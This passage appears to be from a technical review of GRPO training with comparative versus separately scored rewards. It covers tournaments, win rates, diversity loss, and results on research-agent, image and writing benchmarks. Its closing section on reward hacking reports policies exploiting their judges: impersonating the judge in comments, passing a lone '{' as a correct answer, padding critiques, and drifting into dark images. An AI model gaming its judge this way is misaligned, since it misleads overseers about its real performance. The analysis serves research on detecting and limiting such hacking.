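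Yang and colleagues suggest that heats of four with two winners suit the later stages of training, when the answers are close, because they eliminate fewer good answers than a knockout between pairs. After 1,100 steps, the best heat setting scored 55.1 and the best knockout setting 55.0. Across the five numbers of repeats they tried, the knockouts averaged 52.0 and the heats 51.6. With only one training run per setting, these results are not evidence that heats work better.

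Another approach avoids near-ties when choosing the group. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Pro-GRPO, a method for image and video generators. Pro-GRPO starts with a larger group and, during sampling, drops candidates whose predicted rewards cluster together.

### Copies of one answer

A reply's win rate also depends on how often each competing reply appears in the group. Suppose a group of eight contains three different replies, A, B and C, one of which appears six times. Assume that the judge always picks the same winner for a given pair, and that copies of the same reply score half a win against each other. The table compares a judge that prefers A to B and both to C with a judge whose preferences are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A).

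| Group | A, B, C on one scale | A, B, C in a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Six copies of A | 0.64, 0.14, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.14, 0.86 |
| Six copies of B | 1.00, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.86, 0.50, 0.14 |
| Six copies of C | 1.00, 0.86, 0.36 | 0.14, 0.86, 0.50 |

With one scale, copies never change the order of the three replies, but they do change the size of the advantages and, for B, the sign. B's Dr. GRPO advantage is −0.36 in a group full of A and +0.36 in a group full of C. This is normal for a relative reward, which reinforces whatever beats the policy's current answers.

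In the circular case, the top-ranked reply depends on which reply has the most copies in the group. The reply that beats the most common one gets a win rate of 0.86, so C scores far above A when most of the group is A, and far below A when most of the group is B.

Chang and colleagues report a circular preference among images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated for one prompt. Image A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If the group contained only these three, each would have one win and all the advantages would be zero. But the group had a fourth image, D, which beat A and lost to B and C. With D included, B and C have two wins each and A and D have one each, so training would reinforce B and C and suppress A.

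The order can also change without circular preferences if the margins are uneven. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. In a group with six copies of A, one B and one C, the expected win rate is 0.53 for A and 0.48 for B. With six copies of C, one A and one B, it is 0.60 for A and 0.87 for B, even though A still usually beats B directly. This reversal cannot happen under a Bradley–Terry judge.

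Copies also waste judge calls. In a group of eight responses with six identical copies, 15 of the 28 comparisons are between copies. A judge that can't declare a tie has to pick a winner in each of them, so the copies get different advantages for the same text.

### How training narrows a policy's answers

GRPO can lose variety even when several answers are equally good. In a plain gradient step, the push on an answer is proportional to its probability. If two good replies have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 and the same expected advantage, the more common one gets twice the push, and its lead grows. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this with three equally correct one-token answers. Even when all three started equally likely, chance differences in sampling grew until one answer dominated, in training runs of 300 steps. The reward was correctness, with no judge, but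 win rates should have the same effect because they also give equal credit to equally good answers.

Comparing single answers doesn't reveal a loss of variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examined models after their full post-training, which includes more than reinforcement learning. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while the trained models won more than 97% of pairwise comparisons with the original. The judge saw one story from each model, so a polished story can win even if the model writes nearly the same one every time.

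The best measurement of variety under within-group comparative rewards comes from images. Chang and colleagues generated four images for each of 100 prompts and measured how far apart they were in an image-embedding model. After 200 training steps, models trained on separate ratings kept 97.1% of the original model's variety. The figure was 96.3% for all-pairs win rates in one order, 96.0% for shuffled knockouts, 95.4% for PRP and 94.9% for Swap-Pair. PRP and Swap-Pair also improved the images most, so their small extra loss of variety may come from learning more rather than from comparison itself. Swap-Pair and the single listwise message differed by 1.2 points, with an interval that included zero.

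Losses could be larger elsewhere, because these runs used a KL penalty ten times as heavy as the one in the public training configuration, which kept the policy close to the original model. No comparable measurement seems to exist for text policies trained on win rates or tournaments.

A pairwise judge can still narrow a text policy's outputs. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the judge compared each of the policy's answers with a randomly chosen answer from a dataset, and GRPO trained the policy on the verdicts. For two of the value systems the judge was asked to represent, the models tended to collapse into refusing to answer on some datasets. Competition within the group did not cause this collapse, because the opposing answers came from outside the group.

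*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) attributes similar collapses in image generation to the reward model. If that model scores certain styles, compositions or colours higher, repeated training narrows the policy's output to them.

### Why GRPO discounts a diversity bonus

A simple way to protect variety is to add a bonus for being different:

rᵢ = qᵢ + λDᵢ

where qᵢ is the answer's quality, Dᵢ its average distance from its groupmates and λ the weight of the bonus. With two answers, the distance from the first to the second equals the distance from the second to the first. Both get the same bonus, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Two different replies of quality 7 therefore get advantages of zero, exactly like two copies of one such reply.

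In larger groups, part of the bonus survives. Let Φ(y) be the average distance between answer y and the policy's other answers. Writing y brings its author a bonus of λΦ on average, and it also brings the K − 1 groupmates λΦ in total, because each of them is now further from one member of the group. The gradient of the group's average reward counts both amounts, so it gives the bonus a weight of 2. GRPO subtracts the groupmates' share divided by K − 1, which leaves a weight of

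1 − 1/(K − 1) = (K − 2)/(K − 1)

As a fraction of the full weight, this is (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)).

| Group size K | Share of the bonus that remains |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/6 = 1/3 |
| 8 | 6/14 = 3/7 |
| 32 | 30/62 = 15/31 |

The share never reaches one half, even in a very large group, because an answer gets no credit for making its groupmates more distinctive. The last row applies to GAPO, which penalizes answers in proportion to how common they are in a group of 32.

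Gao and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen3.5-9B to choose one of four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus for differing from the other samples in its group. With groups of two, GRPO put all the probability on the best option, even when λ was 5. With λ = 1, it gave the top two options 88% and 12% in groups of four, and 80% and 20% in groups of eight. Team-GRPO, which follows the gradient of the group's average reward, gave the four options about 54%, 29%, 14% and 4%. The differences from the predicted probabilities, summed over the four options, were within 0.02.

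A developer can compensate by multiplying λ by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), where K is the group size. This factor is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight, but no value of λ helps in groups of two. Tripling λ brought GRPO close to the Team-GRPO result in groups of four.

This correction also fails when the reward multiplies quality by diversity, as in DARLING, a method that rewards answers for being both good and distinct. The reward is then qᵢ(1 + λDᵢ), and in a group of two the first answer's advantage is

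A₁ = ½(q₁ − q₂)(1 + λd)

where d is the distance between the two answers. A larger distance only magnifies the difference in quality. In exact calculations, the best choice of λ recovered on average 11% of the optimal group reward for groups of two, 89% for four and 96% for eight.

### Matching the spread of human opinion

GlobalOpinionQA is a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Gao and colleagues asked the same 9-billion-parameter model to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, using one letter. The aim was for its answers, over many samples, to follow that country's distribution t. The reward was a formula:

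rᵢ = 2t(yᵢ) − (share of groupmates that gave the same answer)

The first term favours popular answers and the second penalizes repetition. In a group of two, both answers get the same penalty, so only the popularity term affects GRPO's updates, and the model should always give the most popular answer. For a country whose answers split 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, the theory predicts that groups of two leave only the most popular answer, while groups of eight leave the top two, with shares of about 68% and 32%. Team-GRPO should reproduce the original split.

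Training used about 32,000 question-country pairs and lasted 200 steps, with 256 answers per step for every group size. The test covered 510 new questions. The error, which was 0.20 before training, is the sum of squared differences between the model's shares and the country's.

| Method | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

GRPO with groups of two made the model much worse than it was before training. On 97% of the test items, at least nine in ten of its samples gave the same answer. Dividing by the standard deviation made no real difference, with an error of 0.51. Removing the group baseline lowered the error to 0.13, so the baseline caused most of the damage, not the reward formula. Larger groups prevented the collapse, but the trained model was still barely better than the untrained one.

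This is strong evidence for the predicted effect, since the gap at K = 2 is about ten times the largest difference between repeated runs. But the setting is unusually simple. The target distribution is known, each answer is one letter, there is no judge, and no KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Such a penalty might have made the collapse less severe.

### Open-ended answers on NoveltyBench

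NoveltyBench tests variety on open-ended requests by having the model answer each prompt ten times and counting how many answers are meaningfully different. It also computes a utility score that adds up the quality of the new answers, giving later ones less weight. Gao and colleagues trained the model on 4,000 other prompts for 150 steps, with three runs per setting, and tested it on 400 prompts. The reward was quality times diversity with λ = 2. The quality score came from a pointwise reward model and the distances from an embedding model.

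| Model | Utility | Different answers in ten | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

GRPO gave the best individual answers but often repeated them. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model trained with groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. Raising the diversity weight from 1 to 2 lowered GRPO's count of different answers from 3.19 to 2.65, which is consistent with the formula for groups of two. Team-GRPO mostly preserved existing variety, and its individual answers were slightly worse than GRPO's. Which model is better depends on whether a user reads one answer or several.

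GRPO had also moved further from the original model, which could by itself explain some of the lost variety. When Gao and colleagues compared checkpoints at equal KL divergence, Team-GRPO still led in utility by 0.84 at K = 2 and 0.62 at K = 8. Another concern is that the reward model and the benchmark's scorer belong to the same family. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as an independent judge on 100 prompts, Team-GRPO again led in utility, but by smaller margins of 0.61 and 0.26. The two experiments used a language-model judge only for this check, not in training.

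### A diversity bonus alongside win rates

Only the algebra behind these results carries over to comparative judges. Suppose a developer adds a distance bonus, weighted by λ, to all-pairs win rates. In groups of K answers, GRPO multiplies an answer's own win rate by K/(K − 1) and its bonus by (K − 2)/(K − 1). Relative to the win rate, the bonus therefore has only (K − 2)/K of its intended weight, which is half in groups of four and three quarters in groups of eight. Doubling λ in groups of four, or raising it by a third in groups of eight, restores the intended balance. Applying Team-GRPO to the whole reward would not do this, because it cancels the win rates and trains on the bonus alone. In groups of two, GRPO trains on the win rates alone, whatever the value of λ.

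## Training results with comparative and with separate scoring

A fair test of comparative rewards would train copies of one policy on the same prompts with the same judge, and vary only whether the judge compares answers or scores them one at a time. It would repeat every run, because runs with identical settings can end several points apart, and it would evaluate the trained models with something other than the training judge. Chang and colleagues' image experiments, with 16 runs per reward, come close to meeting these conditions. The papers presenting four other comparative methods each fail to meet at least one of them, and none reports how much its results vary between training runs.

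| Method | Judge in training | Other differences from the separately scored runs | Judge in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament-GRPO | Qwen2.5-72B | None | Qwen2.5-72B |
| ArenaRL | Qwen3-Max | The judge also reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls | Qwen3-Max and Claude-4-Sonnet |
| Pref-GRPO | UnifiedReward-Think | A different judge model | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
| Writing-Zero | A pairwise judge trained for the purpose | A different judge model and training rule | The team's own reward model |

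### One policy and one judge

Yang and colleagues ran the most evenly matched comparison on text. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to research questions on the web and write long reports, always with groups of eight. Under every reward, the judge applied five to seven criteria that GPT-4o had written for each question. For separate scoring, the judge either gave each report one overall score or scored each criterion in its own call. One run with a score per criterion used GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardizes each part of a reward separately within the group. The table shows results on Deep Research Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks.

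| Reward | Score, 600 steps | Score, 1,100 steps | Judge calls per group | Hours, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.13 | 32.13 | – | – |
| One score, Dr. GRPO | 35.95 | 37.38 | 8 | 11.5* |
| One score, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 | 8 | 11.5* |
| Score per criterion, Dr. GRPO | 36.97 | 37.51 | 40–56 | 11.5* |
| Score per criterion, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 | 40–56 | 11.5* |
| Score per criterion, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 | 40–56 | 11.5* |
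| All pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 | 28 | 88.6 |
| 1 knockout | 42.40 | 50.20 | 7 | 59.7 |
| 2 knockouts | 51.01 | 52.96 | 14 | 62.9 |
| 3 knockouts | 52.28 | 47.81 | 21 | 67.8 |
| 4 knockouts | 46.33 | 55.04 | 28 | 73.1 |
| 8 knockouts | 46.98 | 53.84 | 56 | – |

*Average of the five separately scored runs.

Five more runs used heats of four. They scored between 41.17 and 49.99 after 600 steps and between 46.04 and 55.09 after 1,100.

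After 600 steps, at the end of the first pass through the training data, models trained with separate scoring scored 36 to 43 points, compared with 46.25 for all pairs and 52.28 for the best tournament. The fairest comparison is between all pairs and GRPO with one score per report, because both use the original GRPO formula and ask the judge for an overall verdict. All pairs led by 7.7 points after 600 steps and by 18.4 after 1,100, when the model trained on single scores had fallen back to its starting score.

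However, a single score is a weak form of separate scoring. GDPO gained ten points in the second pass and finished 0.14 points above all pairs. Yang and colleagues report in their abstract a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, but that is the best tournament's lead over all pairs. Its lead over GDPO, the strongest baseline, is 4.38 points.

GDPO probably also took much less time than all pairs. At the average pace of the separately scored runs, 1,100 steps take about 21 hours. GDPO may have been slower than that, since scoring every criterion separately takes 40 to 56 calls per group, although Yang and colleagues list only eight for separate scoring. Even if it took twice as long, it would have reached 50.71 in less than half the time all pairs needed to reach 46.25.

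### How much of the tournament lead is luck

Yang and colleagues trained one model per setting. After 600 steps, the model trained with four knockouts scored 5.95 points lower than the one trained with three, even though a fourth knockout should make the ranking more accurate. That gap is almost as large as the 6.03 points by which three knockouts beat all pairs. After 1,100 steps, four knockouts scored 7.2 points higher than three. Yang and colleagues explain such changes by the stage of training and the design of the tournament, but chance differences between runs could produce the same pattern.

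Picking the best of ten tournament settings also exaggerates their lead, because all pairs had only one run. After 600 steps, the ten tournament models averaged 47.1 with a standard deviation of 3.9, which was 0.9 points above all pairs. If ten equally good settings differed only by chance, the best would score about 6 points above their average, and the actual best scored 5.1 points above it. After 1,100 steps, the tournament models averaged 51.8, about a point above all pairs and GDPO. These runs suggest that tournaments train about as well as all pairs with less judging time, but they don't establish a lead of four to six points.

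### The same reports under a second judge

The training judge also scored the benchmark reports, so Yang and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, score ten of the 600-step models, including four trained on heats of four.

| Reward | Training judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.13 | 14.12 |
| One score, Dr. GRPO | 35.95 | 28.13 |
| One score, GRPO | 38.60 | 30.45 |
| Score per criterion, Dr. GRPO | 36.97 | 30.02 |
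| Score per criterion, GRPO | 42.79 | 24.22 |
| Score per criterion, GDPO | 40.61 | 33.53 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 35.50 |
| Heats of four, 1 tournament | 48.79 | 38.64 |
| Heats of four, 2 tournaments | 49.99 | 42.02 |
| Heats of four, 3 tournaments | 42.60 | 38.71 |
| Heats of four, 4 tournaments | 49.90 | 43.06 |

Under the second judge, the five models trained on comparisons took the top five places. If the type of reward made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 252, so luck in individual runs is unlikely to explain the advantage over separate scoring at this stage.

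The smaller differences between models are less reliable. The model trained on three tournaments per group scored below the model trained on all pairs under the training judge, but above it under the second judge. Among the separately scored models, GRPO with a score per criterion dropped from first under the training judge to last under the second. Both judges are Qwen models and may share preferences. The test covers only the 600-step models, before GDPO caught up with the model trained on all pairs.

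Yang and colleagues repeated this scoring three times, found standard deviations of at most 0.1 points, and concluded that the improvements are stable. But the repeats used the same trained models, so they don't measure how much the results would differ after a second training run.

One further experiment used a smaller policy with 3 billion parameters, and another used Qwen3-30B as the judge in both training and testing. In both experiments, every model trained on heats of four beat both GRPO baselines that used separate scores, at 600 and at 1,100 steps. The lead over the better baseline ranged from 1.6 to 8.7 points. Neither experiment included GDPO or all pairs.

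The differences were smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark. The untrained model scored 47.26, the best separately scored model 50.55, and the model trained on all pairs 51.69. Models trained on one to four knockouts scored between 51.05 and 52.54. Separate scoring was enough to produce most of the improvement.

### Agents that plan trips and write research reports

The largest reported gaps come from ArenaRL. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base first on example solutions, then with reinforcement learning. For travel planning and deep research, they measured how often two judges preferred the trained model's output to a fixed answer from a closed-source model, excluding ties. GSPO, one of the baselines, is a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole answers instead of single tokens. The writing column averages scores from three public benchmarks.

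| Training | Travel planning | Deep research | Research reports finished | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.17 |
| GRPO, separate scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.60 |
| GSPO, separate scores | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.03 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.30 |

The win rates for deep research cover only finished reports, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on the 17 reports out of 100 that it finished. If an unfinished report counts as a loss, ArenaRL wins about 64% of the time and GRPO about 4%, slightly less than the model trained only on examples.

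GRPO did not improve travel planning, which makes it a weak baseline. Separate scoring can improve a model, since every separately scored model in the Tournament-GRPO experiments had improved after 600 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the travel-planning failure to bunched, noisy scores, but their results don't rule out poorly chosen settings.

During training, the judge saw only the final answer for GRPO and GSPO, but for ArenaRL it also saw the reasoning and tool calls. The test judges evaluated the reasoning and tool calls too, so part of ArenaRL's lead could come from this extra feedback.

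A later experiment makes it less likely that this explanation accounts for most of the gap. In the ArenaFlow paper, Zhang and colleagues trained models on comparisons of final answers alone, again with Qwen3-Max as the judge and groups of 16.

| Reward | Travel planning | Deep research | Research reports finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| One random groupmate as reference | 25.8% | 40.1% | 88% |
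| All pairs | 32.2% | 47.3% | 96% |

Comparing every pair of responses in a group nearly doubled the travel planning score without showing the judge any reasoning. Using one random response from the group as the reference for the others, as Writing-Zero does, achieved about 60% of the all-pairs gain in travel planning and two thirds of it in deep research. This takes 15 comparisons per group, against 120 for all pairs.

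This experiment doesn't replicate the failure of separate scoring, though, because its GRPO and GSPO figures probably come from the same training runs as those in the ArenaRL paper. The figures match to the last digit on every subtask. Zhang and colleagues did add a third method with separate scores, Reinforce++, which reached 16.8% in travel planning. Comparing all pairs took 960 judge calls to GRPO's 128, and used 13 times as many tokens. Nobody tested whether GRPO would have improved with several scores per answer.

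ArenaRL's results depend heavily on the training recipe. Its travel score was 20.8% with groups of two, 32.5% with groups of eight and 41.8% with groups of 16. The ArenaFlow paper reports 35.9% for a version of ArenaRL that skips the training on examples. Differences of a few points between methods from separate papers are therefore weak evidence about their rewards.

Qwen3-Max was the training judge and, with Claude, one of the two test judges. The reported win rates are averages over both judges, so they don't show how large the gap was under Claude alone. But if there had been no gap between GRPO and ArenaRL in travel planning under Claude, the gap under Qwen3-Max would have had to be about 51 points to produce the average of 25.4. ArenaRL probably had the higher win rate under Claude as well, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

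Better evidence comes from testing the research agents on Deep Research Bench with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge, since it took no part in their training. Zhang and colleagues report scores of 28.6 for GRPO, 34.1 for all pairs and 37.6 for ArenaRL. The gain from comparison therefore held on new tasks and with a judge from another company, at least in single runs.

### Better comparisons or a better judge

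Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts and compared several rewards. As a control, they scored every image separately with UnifiedReward, a pointwise judge, and then converted the scores into win rates by counting how many groupmates each image outscored. This changes the form of the reward without changing the judge. Pref-GRPO instead uses judgments from UnifiedReward-Think, which compares two images at a time.

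| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Wang and colleagues designed UniGenBench, which breaks each of its 600 prompts into specific requirements that Gemini-2.5-Pro marks as met or not. On this benchmark, Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward scores by 5.84 points, but converting the scores into win rates accounts for only 0.70 of those points. On GenEval, the conversion accounts for 0.85 of the 3.25-point gain. The rest of each gain came with the new judge, which differs from UnifiedReward in more than the number of images it takes as input.

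Wang and colleagues call the switch to relative preferences the key stabilizing factor, mainly because win rates reduced a drift towards dark images. The choice of judge affected the quality scores much more than this switch did. Having UnifiedReward-Think rate single images would show how much of the gain comes from comparison. Chang and colleagues, who did use one judge for every reward, also found that comparing all pairs worked better than rating each image separately.

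Pref-GRPO's gains over training on UnifiedReward scores varied across UniGenBench. Scores rose from 34.4 to 47.1 for rendering text and from 32.1 to 44.1 for logical reasoning, but only from 62.4 to 63.3 for grammar.

In another run, Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the scores of the models trained with separate scoring. Such flips shrink every expected difference between win rates by a fifth without changing the order of the expected win rates, so the run tests robustness to random errors but not to a consistent bias in the judge.

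Comparing images was also much faster than comparing research reports. With groups of eight images, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step when the judge compared all pairs and 3 seconds when it scored each image separately.

The Writing-Zero experiments compared two training setups that differed in both the judge and the training rule. Jia and colleagues trained one model with a pairwise judge and their random-reference method, and another with a pointwise reward model and GRPO. They ran this comparison twice, once starting from an untuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and once from their own writing model, which they had already trained on examples.

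| Starting model and reward | WritingBench | The team's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Separate scores | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Tuned writing model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Separate scores | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Pairwise (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The models trained on separate scores beat the pairwise-trained models on the public WritingBench but did worse on the team's own test. Jia and colleagues discount the WritingBench score of 8.87 because that model's texts had become largely unreadable. They don't report this problem for the tuned model trained on separate scores, which also beat its pairwise counterpart on WritingBench, but by only 0.09 points.

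For their own test, Jia and colleagues used a reward model they had trained on human annotations of earlier answers to the same 211 requests. They report that it agrees well with human raters. Neither training run used this reward model as the judge, but the same team built it, and the annotated answers may not resemble those of the newly trained models.

The pairwise judge was the less accurate of the two training judges. On creative and cultural writing, it agreed with human preferences 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the pointwise model. Judge accuracy therefore doesn't explain any advantage the pairwise-trained models may have.

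SERL, in which the policy judges its own answers, has a similar problem with its baselines. Ou and colleagues used it to raise Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, from 52.4% to 59.9%. Self-Rewarding, an earlier method that scores the model's own answers separately, reached 51.3%, but it also trains offline, on pairs collected in advance. Online-DPO, which does compare answers and trains online, reached only 54.1%. SERL also trains the model to judge more consistently, and without that part its result fell to 54.5%, so comparison alone doesn't explain its lead.

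### Results that don't depend on a language-model judge

Most of these gains, including the Tournament-GRPO scores, ArenaRL's win rates, and the SERL results, are measured by one language model's preference for the output of another. The second judge for Tournament-GRPO and Gemini's scores for the research agents make it less likely that the models only adapted to one judge, but language models can share preferences that human readers don't have.

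GenEval is a more independent measure because it uses object-detection software to check whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, color and position. Pref-GRPO raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 62.9 to 70.5, an absolute improvement in following prompts. The score for placing objects correctly rose from 18.5 to 26.0, so most such requests still failed. PickScore and the aesthetic score were also not used in training, but they come from models that predict what people like.

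Training with ArenaRL raised the share of finished reports from 32% to 99%. This is another absolute improvement, since it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. It shows that the agent learned to complete its work within the available context, which matters to users but isn't the same as writing better reports.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ArenaRL on data from the mapping service Amap. For place searches with explicit criteria, they report "a 75% to 83% gain" in accuracy, which most likely means a rise from 75% to 83%. On open-ended travel requests, the company's main metric, which they don't define, rose from 69% to 80%. The place-search result suggests a real improvement on a practical task, but it doesn't show that comparative scoring caused the improvement, because the test included no model trained on separate scores.

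People checked the verdicts of some of the automatic judges but didn't compare the trained models themselves. In the ArenaRL study, the language-model verdicts agreed with human ones in 73.9% of cases. For UniGenBench, five people judged 400 individual requirements, and Gemini agreed with the majority 83% of the time. This agreement supports using the judges to detect large differences. The judges could still be biased towards models trained on comparisons, because the verdicts on which they disagree with people could favor one kind of training.

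Only Jia and colleagues report a human comparison between a model trained on comparisons, Writing-R1, and one trained on separate scores. On 166 requests, raters preferred Writing-R1 to the tuned model it started from in 47 cases and the starting model in 13, with 106 ties, which is clear evidence of improvement. Against the model trained on separate scores, Writing-R1 won 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times. It won 61% of the decided cases, and the 95% interval of about 46% to 74% is compatible with no difference between the two training methods.

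## Learning to please a comparing judge

Most of the gains from comparative training are measured by a judge, and a policy can also win a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge of the late-parcel replies slightly favors any reply that ends with "This reply fully resolves the complaint." Training will tend to make that sentence more common, whether or not it is true. Researchers disagree about whether comparison slows this kind of reward hacking or speeds it up. Some argue that comparison slows it because a win counts once, however strongly the judge favors the sentence. Others argue that comparison trains a policy more efficiently towards whatever the judge favors, including its mistakes.

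### The case that comparison reduces hacking

Wang and colleagues make the first claim in the Pref-GRPO paper, after seeing two pointwise reward models fail. When they trained an image generator on scores from HPSv2, the scores kept rising, but around step 160 image quality collapsed and the colors became badly oversaturated. Under UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

One proposed explanation for the reward hacking is the illusory advantage, the inflation of small score gaps when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. HPSv2's scores were closer together than UnifiedReward's, and the policy exploited HPSv2 earlier, as this explanation predicts. But the two reward models also differ in other ways, which may also have affected the timing.

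Wang and colleagues ran a control that is a better test, in which they computed win rates from UnifiedReward's separate scores. The drift towards dark images became much weaker, though they show this with example images and don't measure brightness. The model trained on win rates also ended with a higher UnifiedReward score than the model trained on the scores themselves (3.20 against 3.14), so a lower score doesn't explain the weaker drift.

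The paper's account of normalization only partly explains this result. Converting scores to win rates doesn't make the updates smaller, because nearly tied images still get advantages as large as those in any other ranking. It does reduce the advantage of an outlier. An image far ahead of seven nearly equal ones gets an advantage of about +2.65 from its score, but only +1.53 from its win rate. If very dark images earn unusually high scores, win rates weaken the incentive to produce them but don't reverse it, because the image with the highest score still wins every comparison.

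*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO training was also steadier with a reward model that reads all the answers together. Validation reward rose steadily with this model, while training with a version that scored answers one at a time was unstable and often failed to converge. But the joint model was also more accurate, averaging 64.8% on six benchmarks in a matched comparison, against 54.0% for single scoring. The steadier training may therefore come from the model's accuracy and not from comparison itself.

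### The case that comparison speeds hacking

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report opposing evidence in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure progress. In the baseline, the judge read one solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct, and the share of favorable votes was the reward. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training.

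As a possible remedy, the researchers showed the judge two solutions from the same policy and asked it to pick the better one. The chosen solution earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would keep the judge from being fooled by an incorrect one, but the policy hacked this reward faster than it hacked the reward in a baseline that used the same number of judgments. Kenton and colleagues conclude that pairwise training moves a policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, but that those preferences depend on more than correctness.

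If 70% of solutions are right, two random solutions to the same problem will both be right or both be wrong at least 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and more often if some problems are easier than others. A judge that checks each solution's correctness separately should give both the same reward, but a judge that must pick a winner has to use something else, such as a confident tone. More than half the comparisons would then reward style alone, even if the judge never made a mistake about correctness.

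The experiment was preliminary and included no held-out problems or close reading of the solutions. The two judges also had different tasks, since one assessed a final answer and the other chose the better solution. The training algorithm is proprietary, so the result may not apply exactly to GRPO.

Using an opponent as a critic did help. In debate training, the same policy also played a critic, which attacked each solution in at most 50 to 150 words and received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A critique points the judge to a possible error, which a second solution may not do. But before the researchers limited the length of critiques, the critic also hacked the judge, winning almost every debate by writing more.

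Liu and colleagues found hacking with GRPO itself when they rewarded each response by its win rate against the others in its group of eight. They trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, and the two agreed on 90% of pairs. The policy trained against the smaller judge still hacked it severely. So did every policy trained against judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that scored each response separately, without reasoning first. Larger judges delayed the hacking, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it. Comparing responses therefore did not reliably prevent hacking, but these runs don't show whether policies hack comparative judges or scoring judges faster.

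### One exploit in a hard group and an easy one

Both claims can be right, depending on which other answers are in the group. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that checked maths answers one at a time against a reference answer and sometimes accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. In seven of twelve matched pairs of runs, the policy learned such an exploit on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On a hard problem, the exploit may be the only answer in its group that the judge accepts, so GRPO gives it a large advantage.

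The table compares this with the effect of win rates in a group of eight. In the hard group, the judge accepts the exploit and rejects seven wrong answers. In the easy group, it accepts the exploit and six right answers, and rejects one wrong answer. The last two columns assume a full ranking without ties.

| Advantage of the exploit under GRPO | Separate verdicts | Win rate, judge prefers the exploit to right answers | Win rate, judge prefers right answers to the exploit |
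|---|---|---|---|
| Hard group | +2.65 | +1.53 | +1.53 |
| Easy group | +0.38 | +1.53 | −1.09 |

In the hard group, comparison reduces the exploit's advantage, as the first claim predicts. In the easy group, the result depends on the judge. If the judge picks a right answer over the exploit when comparing them, comparison suppresses an exploit that separate verdicts would reinforce. If the judge picks the exploit instead, comparison quadruples the exploit's advantage. The DeepMind researchers had hoped for the first outcome, but their result looks more like the second.

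Comparison also lets the policy keep refining an exploit after the judge accepts it in every answer. Separate verdicts give no more signal at that point, but with win rates the policy can still learn which version of the exploit wins most often.

### Beam's three recipes

Reflection trained Beam to beat a fixed outside answer and still had to correct for hacking. It tracked progress with a separate judge, calibrated on human preferences, that compared Beam with six other models on 455 prompts. Under the first recipe, Beam's rating peaked early and then collapsed. Under the second, which used stronger judges and stronger anchors, the rating leveled off early. Under the third, which corrected specific hacks, it rose throughout training.

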